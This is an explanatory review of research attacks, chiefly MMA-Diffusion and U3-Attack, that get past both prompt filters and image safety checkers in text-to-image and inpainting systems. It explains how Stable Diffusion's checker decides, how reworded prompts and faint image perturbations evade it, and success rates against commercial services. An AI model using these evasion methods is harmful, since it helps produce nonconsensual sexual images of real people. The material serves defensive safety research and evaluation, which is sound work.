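# Attacks that evade prompt filters and image safety checkers at once

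## What do prompt filters and image safety checkers look at?

A text-to-image system makes a picture from a written description, and most such systems can also edit uploaded pictures. People misuse both functions, for instance to make sexual images of someone without their consent, so operators add automatic checks. A prompt filter examines the text of a request before the system makes an image, and an image safety checker examines the finished image before the user sees it. Two or more checks in one system form a filter stack, and any of them can block the request.

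*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) got past both a prompt filter and an image safety checker by combining a chosen prompt with a subtly altered input image. The two checks are usually stacked so that the checker will catch whatever the filter misses, but it does not always do so. Explaining this result requires knowing what each check receives, what it computes, and which parts of the process it cannot access.

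### From request to picture

Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a 2022 model that anyone can download and inspect. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes its stages. First, a text encoder turns the user's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. Texts and images with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on some 400 million captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings. The generator then starts from random noise and turns it, step by step, into a compressed version of an image, with the text embedding guiding each step. Finally, a decoder expands the compressed version into pixels.

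After the first stage, the generator uses the prompt's embedding rather than its words, so two sentences with very different wording can produce much the same picture if their embeddings are close together. The picture also depends on the starting noise, so the same sentence with fresh noise gives a different picture, which may be harmless one time and violating the next.

A prompt filter checks the text of the prompt before the image is generated, and an image safety checker examines the pixels afterward. Developers can also use concept erasure, which means changing the generator, or how it is run, so that it is less able to draw a given kind of content. Concept erasure does not block prompts or images by itself.

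Editing an image takes more user input than generating one from a prompt alone. Qu and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion's built-in editing method, in which the model turns the uploaded picture into a noisy starting point and generates a new image from that and the prompt. Inpainting is a more targeted form of editing, in which the model redraws a marked region and largely keeps the rest. Yang and colleagues used inpainting in their editing experiments, with a picture, a mask showing the editable region, and a text prompt as the inputs.

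When a user uploads a picture to edit, the text is only part of the request. "Put him behind bars" is a joke if the picture is a cartoon cat and possibly defamation if it is a photograph of a local councillor, but a prompt filter receives the same four words in both cases. Some systems therefore add an input-image check, which examines the picture before editing begins. This check isn't enough on its own either, because the councillor's photograph is acceptable without the instruction.

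### Three kinds of prompt filter

The simplest prompt filter is a word list, which blocks any request that contains a forbidden term. It costs almost nothing to run, and operators can always explain its decisions. But it checks only the words and not their meaning, so it can miss a request that describes a forbidden scene in other terms and block a harmless one that contains a listed word. For example, a list that includes "breast" blocks requests for a breast cancer leaflet or a chicken breast recipe.

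The second kind is a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to score text. OpenAI's free, widely available moderation model returns scores for thirteen categories of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It also accepts images, but only six of the categories, covering self-harm, violence and most sexual content, apply to them. The other seven, including hate and harassment, apply only to text, so developers can't expect the model to flag an uploaded hate symbol as hate. Other classifiers, such as LatentGuard, compare an embedding of the prompt with embeddings of known harmful concepts and block the prompt when the similarity passes a threshold.

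A classifier can catch a paraphrase that a word list misses if its training data included something similar. According to *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky image requests, the main weakness of such classifiers is that they generalise poorly to kinds of content absent from their training data and adapt poorly when the operator's policy changes.

The third kind gives a large language model the request and a written policy, and asks it to judge the request against the policy. An operator can change the policy by editing a document instead of retraining a model, but the results depend on how well the document is written. The clearest measurements of this effect come from judging images rather than prompts. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V to classify images as safe or unsafe, first with a bare instruction and then with definitions of each forbidden category.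 Its score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.61 to 0.68, and to 0.71 when the instruction also told the model to set aside its own idea of what is unsafe.

Two error rates describe any of these filters. The miss rate is the share of violating requests or images that a filter lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable ones that it stops. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran three prompt filters over the same 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests in standard American English. NSFW-T, an open classifier, missed 28% of the harmful requests and blocked 16% of the harmless ones. LatentGuard missed 63% and blocked 4%, and the OpenAI Moderation API missed 70% and blocked 0.2%. None of the three had the lowest rate for both errors. A service that blocked one harmless request in six would soon lose its users, while a filter that misses 70% of harmful requests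 leaves most of them for later checks to catch. Each result also applies to only one threshold, and an operator who changes the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

A prompt filter's results depend as much on what it learned to detect as on how strict it is. In *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran several collections of prompts through five text filters. One collection came from posts on the message board 4chan, which Qu and colleagues had selected for *Unsafe Diffusion* because an automatic scorer rated them severely toxic. Another, I2P, contains prompts that people wrote for image generators and that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, often without explicitly asking for them. Detoxify, a classifier for abusive comments, passed 0.6% of the 4chan prompts and 98% of the I2P prompts, because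 a calm description of a disturbing scene contains no abusive language. The gap was smaller for the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded, but they still passed about half of I2P and roughly 7% of the 4chan set. Not every I2P prompt that passed is a clear error, since many look innocent as text. Every prompt filter has this limitation because it checks the prompt before the picture exists.

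### How Stable Diffusion's checker decides

Researchers most often attack the checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, which follows a simple rule that its developers did little to explain. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP as the parent model and gives "More information needed" for most other details. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the rule from the public code.

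The checker first runs the finished image through CLIP's image encoder, which gives an embedding of 768 numbers. It then measures how close this embedding is to 17 stored ones, each representing a forbidden concept. The developers made the stored embeddings by running short phrases through CLIP's text encoder, which works because CLIP places pictures near the words that describe them. The checker measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two embeddings after each is scaled to length one. It is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. The thresholds are this low because even a picture and a matching phrase rarely score anywhere near 1 in CLIP.

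Three further embeddings stand for "special care" concepts, all of them depictions of children. A match with one of these does not block the image. It makes the other 17 comparisons slightly stricter. In the code that Hugging Face (2023) published, each of the 17 concepts receives a score:

score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

The adjustment is 0.01 if the image matched a special-care concept and 0 otherwise. The code rounds each score to three decimals. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, it flags the image and the user gets a black rectangle.

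Suppose, with invented numbers and three stored concepts instead of 17, that a picture comes out like this:

| Stored concept | Threshold | Similarity | Score | Score after a special-care match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.170 | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.205 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.150 | −0.050 | −0.040 |

Ordinarily, all three scores are negative and the picture passes. If the picture also matches a special-care concept, concept B's score rises above zero and the checker blocks it. One positive score is enough to block a picture, but near misses do not add up, so a picture just under all 17 thresholds still passes.

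This design has several limits. The developers published only the stored embeddings, not the phrases behind them, but Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and came close on the other two. All of them concerned nudity or sexual content. Violence and gore were not on the list, so the checker lets them through even without an attack. The checker also uses a single embedding for the whole image, so a lot of harmless detail around a violating element can move that embedding away from the stored concept. CLIP's associations can also be odd. When Rando and colleagues asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15, none of them explicit. It blocked none when the same scene showed Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman.

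The checker protects a system only if the operator leaves it on. Qu and colleagues removed it for *Unsafe Diffusion* to collect the images it would have hidden, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can do the same. The attacks in this literature matter for services that keep the checks on and take requests from the public.

### Q16 and MHSC

Many studies also use two other checkers, sometimes as the defence and sometimes to test whether an attack produced a violating picture.

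Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built Q16 for a different purpose, to help answer a question on a standard form for documenting datasets. Question 16 asks whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety. Q16 also uses CLIP's image encoder, but it compares the picture with just two embeddings, one for acceptable and one for inappropriate, and picks the nearer. The researchers created both embeddings by putting written phrases through CLIP's text encoder, then optimised them to separate pictures that a large panel of people had rated morally good from those rated morally bad.

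Q16's developers tuned it to flag too many images rather than too few, because a person would review the results. It flagged about 40,500 of the roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, including hundreds of gas masks, revolvers and ticks. That suits a curator making a first pass, but an image generator that blocked harmless pictures, such as those of ticks, would frustrate users.

*Unsafe Diffusion* introduced MHSC, the multi-headed safety classifier. It puts five small classifiers on top of CLIP's image encoder, one each for sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content, and treats a picture as unsafe if any of the five flags it. Qu and colleagues labelled 800 generated images, trained MHSC on 60% of them and tested it on the rest. MHSC found 78% of the unsafe test images, compared with 73% for Q16 and 52% for Stable Diffusion's checker. About half of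 the images Q16 flagged were safe.

The comparison favors MHSC, which was trained on images from the same prompts, labeled by the same three people. Stable Diffusion's checker was marked down on four categories it was not designed to cover. *UnsafeBench*, which Qu and colleagues built a year later, is a fairer test. It contains about 10,000 real and generated images and scores each checker only on the categories within its scope. The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of flagged images that are violations with the share of violating images that the checker flags. A perfect score is 1.

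| Checker | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Hate | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.785 | – | – | – | – |
| Q16 | – | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.533 | 0.482 |
| MHSC | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.426 | 0.292 | 0.600 |

Stable Diffusion's checker covers only sexual content, which Q16 does not cover. An image that passes one may be the kind the other is meant to block, so saying that an image passed a safety checker means little without naming the checker. Scores also differ between real and generated images. Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.833 on real photographs of sexual content but 0.727 on generated ones, while MHSC, which had trained on generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815. *UnsafeBench* reports only moderate agreement among its annotators on what counts as unsafe, so the labels are uncertain too.

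### A production stack in 2026

Commercial services have moved well beyond word lists and CLIP comparisons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes checks at several points. Before a request reaches the image generator, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. If the request goes through, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all the text and every uploaded image on their way into the generator and can stop the process. The system also analyses the uploaded image and the prompt together to catch malicious edits. The same safety model then examines the finished image before the user sees it.

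The older designs lack this joint analysis. It addresses the case of the councillor's photograph, where neither the sentence nor the picture reveals the problem on its own. A model that reasons about intent should also be harder to evade by rewording a prompt than a list of terms is. In OpenAI's own test, about 1% of deliberately difficult prompts still put a violating picture on the screen. Because the same model checks both inputs and outputs, a kind of content that it misjudges could in principle get past it twice.

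### One request, several readings

The prompt filter checks the words of the request. The generator works from an embedding of those words, random noise and, in an edit, the uploaded pixels. An image safety checker such as Stable Diffusion's examines only the resulting image. Different teams may have trained these three components on different data for different purposes, and nothing in the system ensures that they interpret the request the same way.

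*Not Safe for All* shows that such a disagreement can arise without an attacker. Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite their prompts in five varieties of English, then translated them back to confirm that the meaning had survived. In Chicano English, NSFW-T's false-block rate rose from 16% to 44%. LatentGuard caught 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts when they were in African American Vernacular English, and OpenAI's API caught 3 points fewer. Random typing errors that moved the embeddings equally far did not explain the shifts. Dialect changed the filters' verdicts but had little effect on the generated images.

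The generator can also cause disagreement. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu and colleagues gave four generators 500 ordinary photo captions, which any filter should pass, and MHSC classed 0.5% of the resulting pictures as unsafe. Inspection confirmed that some of them were. Qu and colleagues also suggested that a generator that understands harmful prompts better will probably draw more of what they describe. The results in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) are consistent with this. Image generators built on multimodal language models, which handle text and pictures together, produced unsafe images more often than diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, according to two different graders, one of them MHSC. If the generator understands an indirect request that the filter does not, the request passes the filter and the generator draws it.

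An input must meet three conditions to get past a system that checks both the prompt and the generated image. The prompt filter must accept the text, the generator must still produce the violating image, and the checker must accept that image. Ordinary misuse meets all three only by luck, but an attacker searches for inputs that do. For images, the usual tool is an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input chosen to make a model misclassify it. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice.

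The models that process prompts and images are not necessarily independent of one another. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, its safety checker, Q16 and MHSC are all built on versions of CLIP. Their final decisions differ, but they are based on related representations of text and images.

### What the attacker can see, and how researchers count success

The difficulty of the search depends on the attacker's access. White-box attackers can inspect the model's internal numbers and calculate how a small change to the input would change its score. Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion and its checker has this access. Black-box attackers, such as users of a commercial service, see only the system's responses. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of access. Access can also be mixed, as when an operator puts a private filter in front of an open generator.

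Black-box attackers can build an attack against an open model and send the result to a closed one, hoping that the two make similar mistakes. An attack transfers when it is built on one system and succeeds against another. Shared ancestry, such as descent from CLIP, is one reason to expect some transfer. An adaptive attacker designs or revises an attack with the deployed defences in mind, so a defence that stops earlier attacks may be much less effective against an adaptive one.

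Papers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR). ASR-N is the share of attack inputs for which at least one of N generated images succeeds. If each image had an independent 30% chance of success, ASR-1 would be 30% and ASR-4 would be 76%, since all four images would fail only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time. Images from the same input tend to succeed or fail together, so real gaps are often smaller. A filter's miss rate is measured on a fixed set of violating cases, while an attack success rate is measured on inputs built to get through. An attack also counts as a success only if the system produces the image.

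## What did MMA-Diffusion show about using both checks together?

Yang and colleagues presented MMA-Diffusion in June 2024 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. Earlier attacks on image generators had mostly changed only the prompt. The researchers reported that none had passed both a prompt filter and an image safety checker while producing the particular picture the attacker wanted. *Responsible Diffusion*, a 2025 survey of safety research on diffusion models, cites the attack for getting past both.

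In the joint test, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time against Stable Diffusion with both checks on, compared with about 88% with only the image checker on. This small difference may understate the value of a second check, because the researchers had built the attack so that this particular prompt filter could catch almost nothing, and they had complete access to the image checker.

### What the attacker knows

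The attacker in this study starts with a plain description of a forbidden picture. An attempt succeeds only if the system returns a picture that breaks the rules and matches the description. The system may have a prompt filter, an image safety checker or both, and the attack has a separate part for evading each. The system does not check input images.

The text half of the attack works because the filter looks for forbidden words, while the generator uses the prompt's embedding, which represents its meaning. A prompt can therefore avoid every forbidden word and still produce the forbidden image.

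The image half of the attack alters the uploaded picture, too faintly for a person to notice, so that the edited result scores below all the checker's thresholds. The checker examines only the edited result, not the upload, so the alteration has to survive editing and still affect the checker's scores.

The two halves of the attack require very different access. For the text half, attackers need an open text encoder, such as Stable Diffusion's, and a guess at which words the filter forbids. The guess need not be exact, because they can avoid more words than the filter does. For the image half, Yang and colleagues used the complete generator and the complete checker, including its stored concepts and thresholds, and a customer of a commercial service normally has neither.

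### The altered prompts on their own

Yang and colleagues first tested the text half without any uploaded pictures. They chose 1,000 captions that an automatic scorer had rated as almost certainly sexual. They confirmed that each caption triggered Stable Diffusion's checker, and that none did after they deleted the forbidden words. So if an altered prompt produced an explicit picture, it had restored the meaning lost with those words.

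On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 83% of the altered prompts produced at least one explicit picture in four attempts (ASR-4), averaged over three automatic judges: Q16, MHSC and Stable Diffusion's own checker. The researchers also tested the prompts on two generators they had not used to build them. ASR-4 was 74% on SDXL, a larger successor with two text encoders, and 77% on Safe Latent Diffusion, a form of concept erasure that steers the generator away from a fixed set of concepts during generation. About 1,000 human-written sexual prompts from I2P scored 61% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7% on SDXL and 33% on Safe Latent Diffusion. The comparison is loose because many I2P prompts do not explicitly ask for what they produce.

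The researchers think the attack transfers because the text encoders learned from similar data and so represent meaning in similar ways. The generator must also be able to draw what the prompt asks for. On an open reimplementation of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which draws less accurately, the attack succeeded only 5% of the time with one picture per prompt, but 60% of the time with 25.

Altered prompts often contain fragments that are not words, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 remove everything not in a dictionary. About 87% of the cleaned prompts still produced explicit pictures. Operators will catch some of these prompts if they block any that contain gibberish, but deleting the gibberish and running the rest stops few of them.

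These high rates do not describe a system with both checks, because the judges were image checkers and a picture counted as a success when a judge flagged it. Stable Diffusion's own checker flagged at least one picture in four for 80% of the prompts. If the researchers had used it as a defence, it would have blocked all of those flagged pictures.

The safety checker would not have caught everything. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) later ran MMA-Diffusion's prompts through an older version of Stable Diffusion with the checker on, and it let 53% of the resulting pictures through. That count includes any pictures that turned out harmless, so the share of explicit pictures that escaped must be lower. To get explicit pictures reliably, an attacker also has to defeat the checker.

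### Adding the second check

Yang and colleagues ran the joint test on image editing rather than image generation. To avoid using real people, they took pictures of synthetic ones from Midjourney's public gallery. They marked the region to redraw and prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to show the person naked. Without an attack, the checker blocked the results. They then produced 60 altered input pictures and had six people judge the output. An attempt counted as a success only if the output passed the checker and the judges found it explicit, so alterations that passed the checker only by spoiling the edit didn't count.

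MMA-Diffusion tested ordinary prompts against the image checker alone, and altered prompts against a word-list filter and the image checker together. It repeated both tests with MHSC and Q16 in place of Stable Diffusion's checker.

| Prompt and measure | Stable Diffusion's checker | MHSC | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, ASR-4 | 88.52% | 30.91% | 20.00% |
| Altered prompt, ASR-4 | 85.48% | 29.09% | 20.00% |
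| Ordinary prompt, ASR-1 | 78.69% | 23.64% | 15.45% |
| Altered prompt, ASR-1 | 75.52% | 22.45% | 13.36% |

Adding the filter to Stable Diffusion's checker lowered the attacker's success by about three percentage points on either measure, or roughly two pictures out of 60. The 95% confidence interval around the first figure alone runs from about 78% to 94%, so the sample is too small to establish that the filter made any difference to this attacker.

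It is also weak evidence of how many bad prompts a filter catches, because the researchers filtered prompts with the same word list they had built the attack to avoid. An altered prompt could therefore almost never trigger the filter. Any loss probably came from the generator, which may follow an altered prompt slightly less faithfully than a plain one.

The ordinary prompts all asked for nudity explicitly, so the word list would have blocked every one of them and cut the success rate from 88.52% to zero. The same filter was close to useless against an attacker who knew which words it blocked.

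The joint test does establish that the two halves of the attack combine with little interference. Each half could have disrupted the other, because the altered prompt changes what the generator draws, and the alteration to the picture depends on what the generator draws. If they had, using both checks would have been stronger than using either alone, even against this attacker. Instead, the attacker could deal with the two checks more or less separately.

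### Checkers the attack was not built to beat

The results for MHSC and Q16 are more encouraging for defenders. Yang and colleagues altered the pictures to fool Stable Diffusion's checker, then tried them unchanged on the other two. With an ordinary prompt, ASR-4 fell from 88.52% for Stable Diffusion's checker to 30.91% for MHSC and 20.00% for Q16. (These figures follow the paper's table; its text swaps the last two.) All three checkers use versions of CLIP's image encoder, but that was not enough for most of the attack to transfer.

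Even the remaining successes may have little to do with the attack. The researchers confirmed that Stable Diffusion's checker blocked the edits when the input was unaltered, but they report no such test for the other two checkers, MHSC and Q16. Both miss many violating pictures even without an attack. In the earlier test by Qu and colleagues, MHSC missed 22% and Q16 missed 27%. In the MMA-Diffusion test, single pictures got past them 24% and 15% of the time, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different pictures and the earlier one covered violence and politics as well as sex. Still, the alterations may have had no effect on these two checkers.

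Replacing Stable Diffusion's checker with Q16 would stop much legitimate work along with the attacks, because Q16 flags images so freely. The result supports hiding which checker is in use from attackers more strongly than it supports choosing any particular one.

### Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai

Yang and colleagues also tested two commercial services in the autumn of 2023, using only the text half of the attack. They could not see the services' filters and did not upload any altered pictures, so the results are not evidence about joint attacks on commercial systems.

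They took 30 descriptions of forbidden pictures in six themes from *Unsafe Diffusion* and made ten altered prompts for each. For 83% of the descriptions on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai, at least one of the ten prompts got past the filter and gave a picture that human judges accepted as a good match. The results for individual prompts look quite different:

| Theme | Prompts | Midjourney: passed filter | Midjourney: succeeded overall | Leonardo.Ai: passed filter | Leonardo.Ai: succeeded overall |
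|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 50 | 22% | 3.96% | 64% | 38% |
| Gore | 30 | 55% | 28% | 100% | 87% |
| Horror | 90 | 70% | 41% | 100% | 86% |
| Racism | 30 | 63% | 10% | 100% | 73% |
| Politics | 50 | 66% | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Well-known people | 50 | 100% | 49% | 100% | 58% |

On Midjourney, 22% of the prompts for adult content passed the filter, and 18% of those produced such content, for an overall rate of 3.96%, or about two prompts in 50. Those 50 prompts came from five descriptions, so at most about two of the five can have succeeded. The headline figure of 83% came mainly from horror, politics and the other themes that Midjourney policed less strictly. On Leonardo.Ai, the overall rate for adult content was 38%, nearly ten times Midjourney's.

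The test does not show why so few of the adult prompts that passed Midjourney's filter produced explicit pictures. Midjourney's generator may have been poor at drawing them, or the company may have had another check that the researchers could not see.

A pass rate of 100% can mean that a service had no rule against the content, rather than that the attack fooled a filter. The researchers found that Leonardo.Ai's filter checked only for explicit content, so every prompt in the other five themes went through, and the plain descriptions might well have gone through too. Midjourney had no defence against pictures of well-known people. Operators can fix these gaps by adding the missing rules.

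Other attempts passed the filter, but the generator didn't produce the intended picture. On Midjourney, 63% of the prompts on racist themes got through, but only 16% of those gave a picture that the judges accepted. The attack also avoided the names of well-known people, since a filter might forbid them, and without a name the generator often drew someone related, such as Barack Obama when the target was Joe Biden. A word list can therefore hamper attackers even when they evade it, because some forbidden words have no good substitute.

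### The same prompts against stronger filters

A word list is about the weakest prompt filter an operator could choose. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng et al., 2025) compared a dozen filters on 5,750 violating prompts, 2,000 of them from MMA-Diffusion, and 10,000 harmless ones. The word list caught 16% of the violating prompts and blocked 2% of the harmless ones. An open trained classifier caught 83% but blocked 15% of the harmless prompts.

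Commercial filters were much better than the word list at blocking MMA-Diffusion's prompts. In tests by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service let 30% through, Microsoft's 15% and Amazon's 13%. The three services blocked no more than 4% of ordinary captions. An open classifier let only 3% of the attack prompts through, but it also blocked about a third of the ordinary captions.

If the joint test had used one of these commercial filters, the second check would probably have lowered the attack's success rate by far more than three points. But the altered prompts were easy for these filters to catch, because the attack aimed only to avoid listed words and often left strings that no ordinary user would type. Sexual prompts that used natural-sounding euphemisms were much harder to catch. In the same tests, OpenAI's service let through 97% of them and Amazon's let through 86%. A filter's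 results against MMA-Diffusion therefore don't reliably predict its results against other attacks.

Several of MMA-Diffusion's developers later built GuardT2I (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a filter aimed at the weakness that the attack's text half exploits. It uses a language model trained to turn the generator's embedding of a prompt back into words, and it blocks the request if those words include forbidden ones or differ too much from what the user typed. With the filter set to block about 5% of harmless prompts, MMA-Diffusion's success rate was 10%. A version of the attack revised to fool GuardT2I as well reached 16%, or 24% with twice as much searching.

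The GuardT2I paper compares these last figures with the 85.48% that MMA-Diffusion achieved against Stable Diffusion's checker. The comparison is misleading because the 85.48% came from the joint test, where the attacker also altered the input picture. GuardT2I also did worse when Qi and colleagues tested it. It let through 18% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts and blocked 73% of the harmless captions in one collection and 48% in another. Few services could tolerate that many false blocks, so operators may not be able to achieve the filter's low miss rate in practice.

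Researchers still use MMA-Diffusion's prompts as a standard test, but they now report far lower success rates. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that finds and redraws unsafe parts of a picture as it is being generated. Without this defence, the prompts succeeded 5.25% of the time on SDXL, compared with 74% in the original study, and 4.25% of the time on FLUX.1-dev, a newer open generator.

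Safer generators cannot explain most of that fall, since both studies used early releases of SDXL. The newer baselines come from Jin and colleagues, who count an attack as successful only if the picture is harmful and matches the original forbidden request. The 2024 test on open generators counted any picture that an automatic judge flagged, whether or not it matched the request.

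## Why are image editing and inpainting harder to guard?

When someone generates a picture from text alone, their words are their only influence on the pixels that the image safety checker inspects. Someone who edits a photograph also supplies pixels, many of which remain in the finished picture, so an attacker can use them to influence the checker directly. Editing can also do harm without any attack, as in the example of the councillor's photograph.

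### The user's pixels reach the checker

Inpainting shows this most clearly. Suppose a user uploads a picture u and marks a region to redraw. Let M be 1 inside that region and 0 outside it, and let g be what the model draws. Then, pixel by pixel,

finished picture ≈ M × g + (1 − M) × u

In text-only generation, M is 1 everywhere and u drops out. If the user marks a third of a photograph for editing, the other two-thirds of the image the checker inspects comes from the user. The two sides are only approximately equal because Stable Diffusion slightly changes even the parts it should keep.

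Stable Diffusion's checker computes a single embedding for the whole image, including the background retained from the original. An attacker can alter that background to change the checker's score, whereas any effect from an ordinary photograph's background is accidental.

*Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents U3-Attack, which exploits the retained region in this way. A single U3-Attack alteration works on many uploaded pictures, whereas MMA-Diffusion needed a new one for each. Yan and colleagues tried both attacks on the same 61 editing cases with Stable Diffusion 1.5, making four pictures per case. After removing U3-Attack's alteration, they used automatic graders to judge whether the results were explicit.

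| Checker | U3-Attack: at least one of four | U3-Attack: all four | MMA-Diffusion: at least one of four | MMA-Diffusion: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 98.4% | 95.1% | 83.6% | 60.7% |
| MHSC | 54.1% | 14.8% | 23.0% | 9.8% |
| Q16 | 36.1% | 4.9% | 16.4% | 6.6% |

Yan and colleagues built U3-Attack with full access to Stable Diffusion's checker, and it failed against that checker in only one of the 61 cases. They did not use MHSC or Q16 to build it, so those rows show how well the attack transfers to other checkers. As with MMA-Diffusion, some of the successes in those rows may be images the checkers would have missed anyway. But U3-Attack beat MMA-Diffusion by 31 percentage points on MHSC and 20 on Q16, which is hard to explain unless its alteration affected both checkers.

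The transfer was unreliable, though. All four pictures got past MHSC in nine cases and past Q16 in three, compared with four for MMA-Diffusion. A service that limits retries or suspends accounts after a few blocks would face success rates closer to these lower figures. MHSC and Q16 also both use CLIP's image encoder, as does Stable Diffusion's checker, although Yan and colleagues describe them as entirely dissimilar to it in design. Success against them is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a checker that doesn't use CLIP.

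Better evidence on that point comes from Runway, a company that sells image and video tools. Its inpainting service had both a prompt filter and an image safety checker, and the researchers could inspect neither. They tested 61 cases with four attempts each. U3-Attack succeeded at least once in 36.1% of cases when graded by Stable Diffusion's checker, 39.3% with MHSC and 32.8% with Q16. The corresponding rates for MMA-Diffusion were roughly 8%, 9% and 12%. The paper's abstract reports a fourfold improvement, which matches the results from the first two graders, but the improvement was less than threefold with Q16. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around 36.1% runs from about 25% to 49%.

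An attacker with no inside knowledge got past Runway's commercial filters in about a third of cases when allowed four tries at each. That is serious for the people in the photographs, though the rate is far below the 98.4% against the open checker. Runway was tested as a whole service, so we can't tell which of its two checks stopped the other attempts.

This also doesn't prove that Runway's editor was easier to attack than its text-only generator. Yan and colleagues attacked the generator with altered prompts alone, and 53.9% of those prompts produced at least one successful picture out of four, a higher rate than for editing. But the generator test included politics and gore, which a service may police less strictly, while the editing test covered only nudity. A fair comparison would use the same forbidden content in both tests.

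### When the photograph and the instruction both look harmless

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis, without the women's consent. One woman told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype", according to Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026).

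An image safety checker that examines only the finished picture is unlikely to catch an edit that puts a woman in a bikini without her consent. A similar picture would be acceptable in a swimwear catalogue, and the checker has no information about her original clothes or whether she agreed to the change. Lowering its threshold enough to block the edit would also block the catalogue picture.

The problem extends beyond sexual images. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and pictures, includes editing tests in which a safe picture and an instruction that is harmless on its own combine to produce an unsafe result. For instance, changing the object in someone's hand can turn an ordinary scene into a threatening one.

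App stores face a similar problem when deciding which tools to allow. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that advertise undressing people, but general-purpose editing tools such as face swappers can produce the same pictures, and an app's description, like an edit instruction, reveals little about a particular edit. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) audited such apps and found most of them unsafe.

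A service could handle such cases by considering the photograph and the instruction together. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested how much each affects the decisions of working services. They took 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures from *UnsafeBench* and paired each with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as a request to improve the quality. Three would reduce harm, for example by obscuring sensitive content, and three openly asked for something harmful. Because the instructions were the same, any difference in the services' decisions on safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

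The table shows the share of requests that each service blocked. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 mini and Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, all of which now have successors.

| Instruction | Picture | Gemini | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Harm-reducing | Safe | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
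| Harm-reducing | Unsafe | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Openly harmful | Safe | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Openly harmful | Unsafe | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

On Gemini and GPT, whether a request was blocked depended mostly on the instruction. An unsafe picture raised the block rate by only about 14 percentage points on Gemini and 16 on GPT when the instruction was neutral, and the picture made almost no difference when the instruction was openly harmful. The instruction's particular words may matter more than its meaning. GPT blocked every request that used one harmful instruction but only two-thirds of those that used another, although OpenAI's moderation model gave both instructions the same score.

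Qwen, by contrast, blocked 11% to 12% of requests on unsafe pictures and about 2% on safe ones, almost regardless of the instruction. This suggests that the blocks depended mainly on the picture, although *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* attributes them to basic text filtering. A copy of the underlying model that the researchers ran themselves blocked nothing, so the blocks must come from checks that Alibaba added around it.

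Some of the unblocked requests in the table are not failures. A news editor may have a good reason to brighten a war photograph, and the researchers accept that refusing neutral edits to unsafe pictures is debatable. Refusing edits that reduce harm is harder to defend. Gemini and GPT both refused about a fifth of requests to obscure or anonymise something in an unsafe picture, though a safety team would usually welcome such edits.

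The input picture made the most difference for sexual content, where Gemini allowed 65.2% of requests on safe pictures and 24.4% on unsafe ones. An input-image check that recognises nudity is therefore feasible, and it stops people from editing pictures that are already explicit. It doesn't help when a stranger wants to undress someone in a holiday photograph, because the person is clothed and the photograph passes the check. The benchmark doesn't test this case either, since its harmful instructions are recognisable as harmful whatever the picture. High block rates on those instructions don't show that a service would block an instruction that is harmful only because of the photograph it accompanies.

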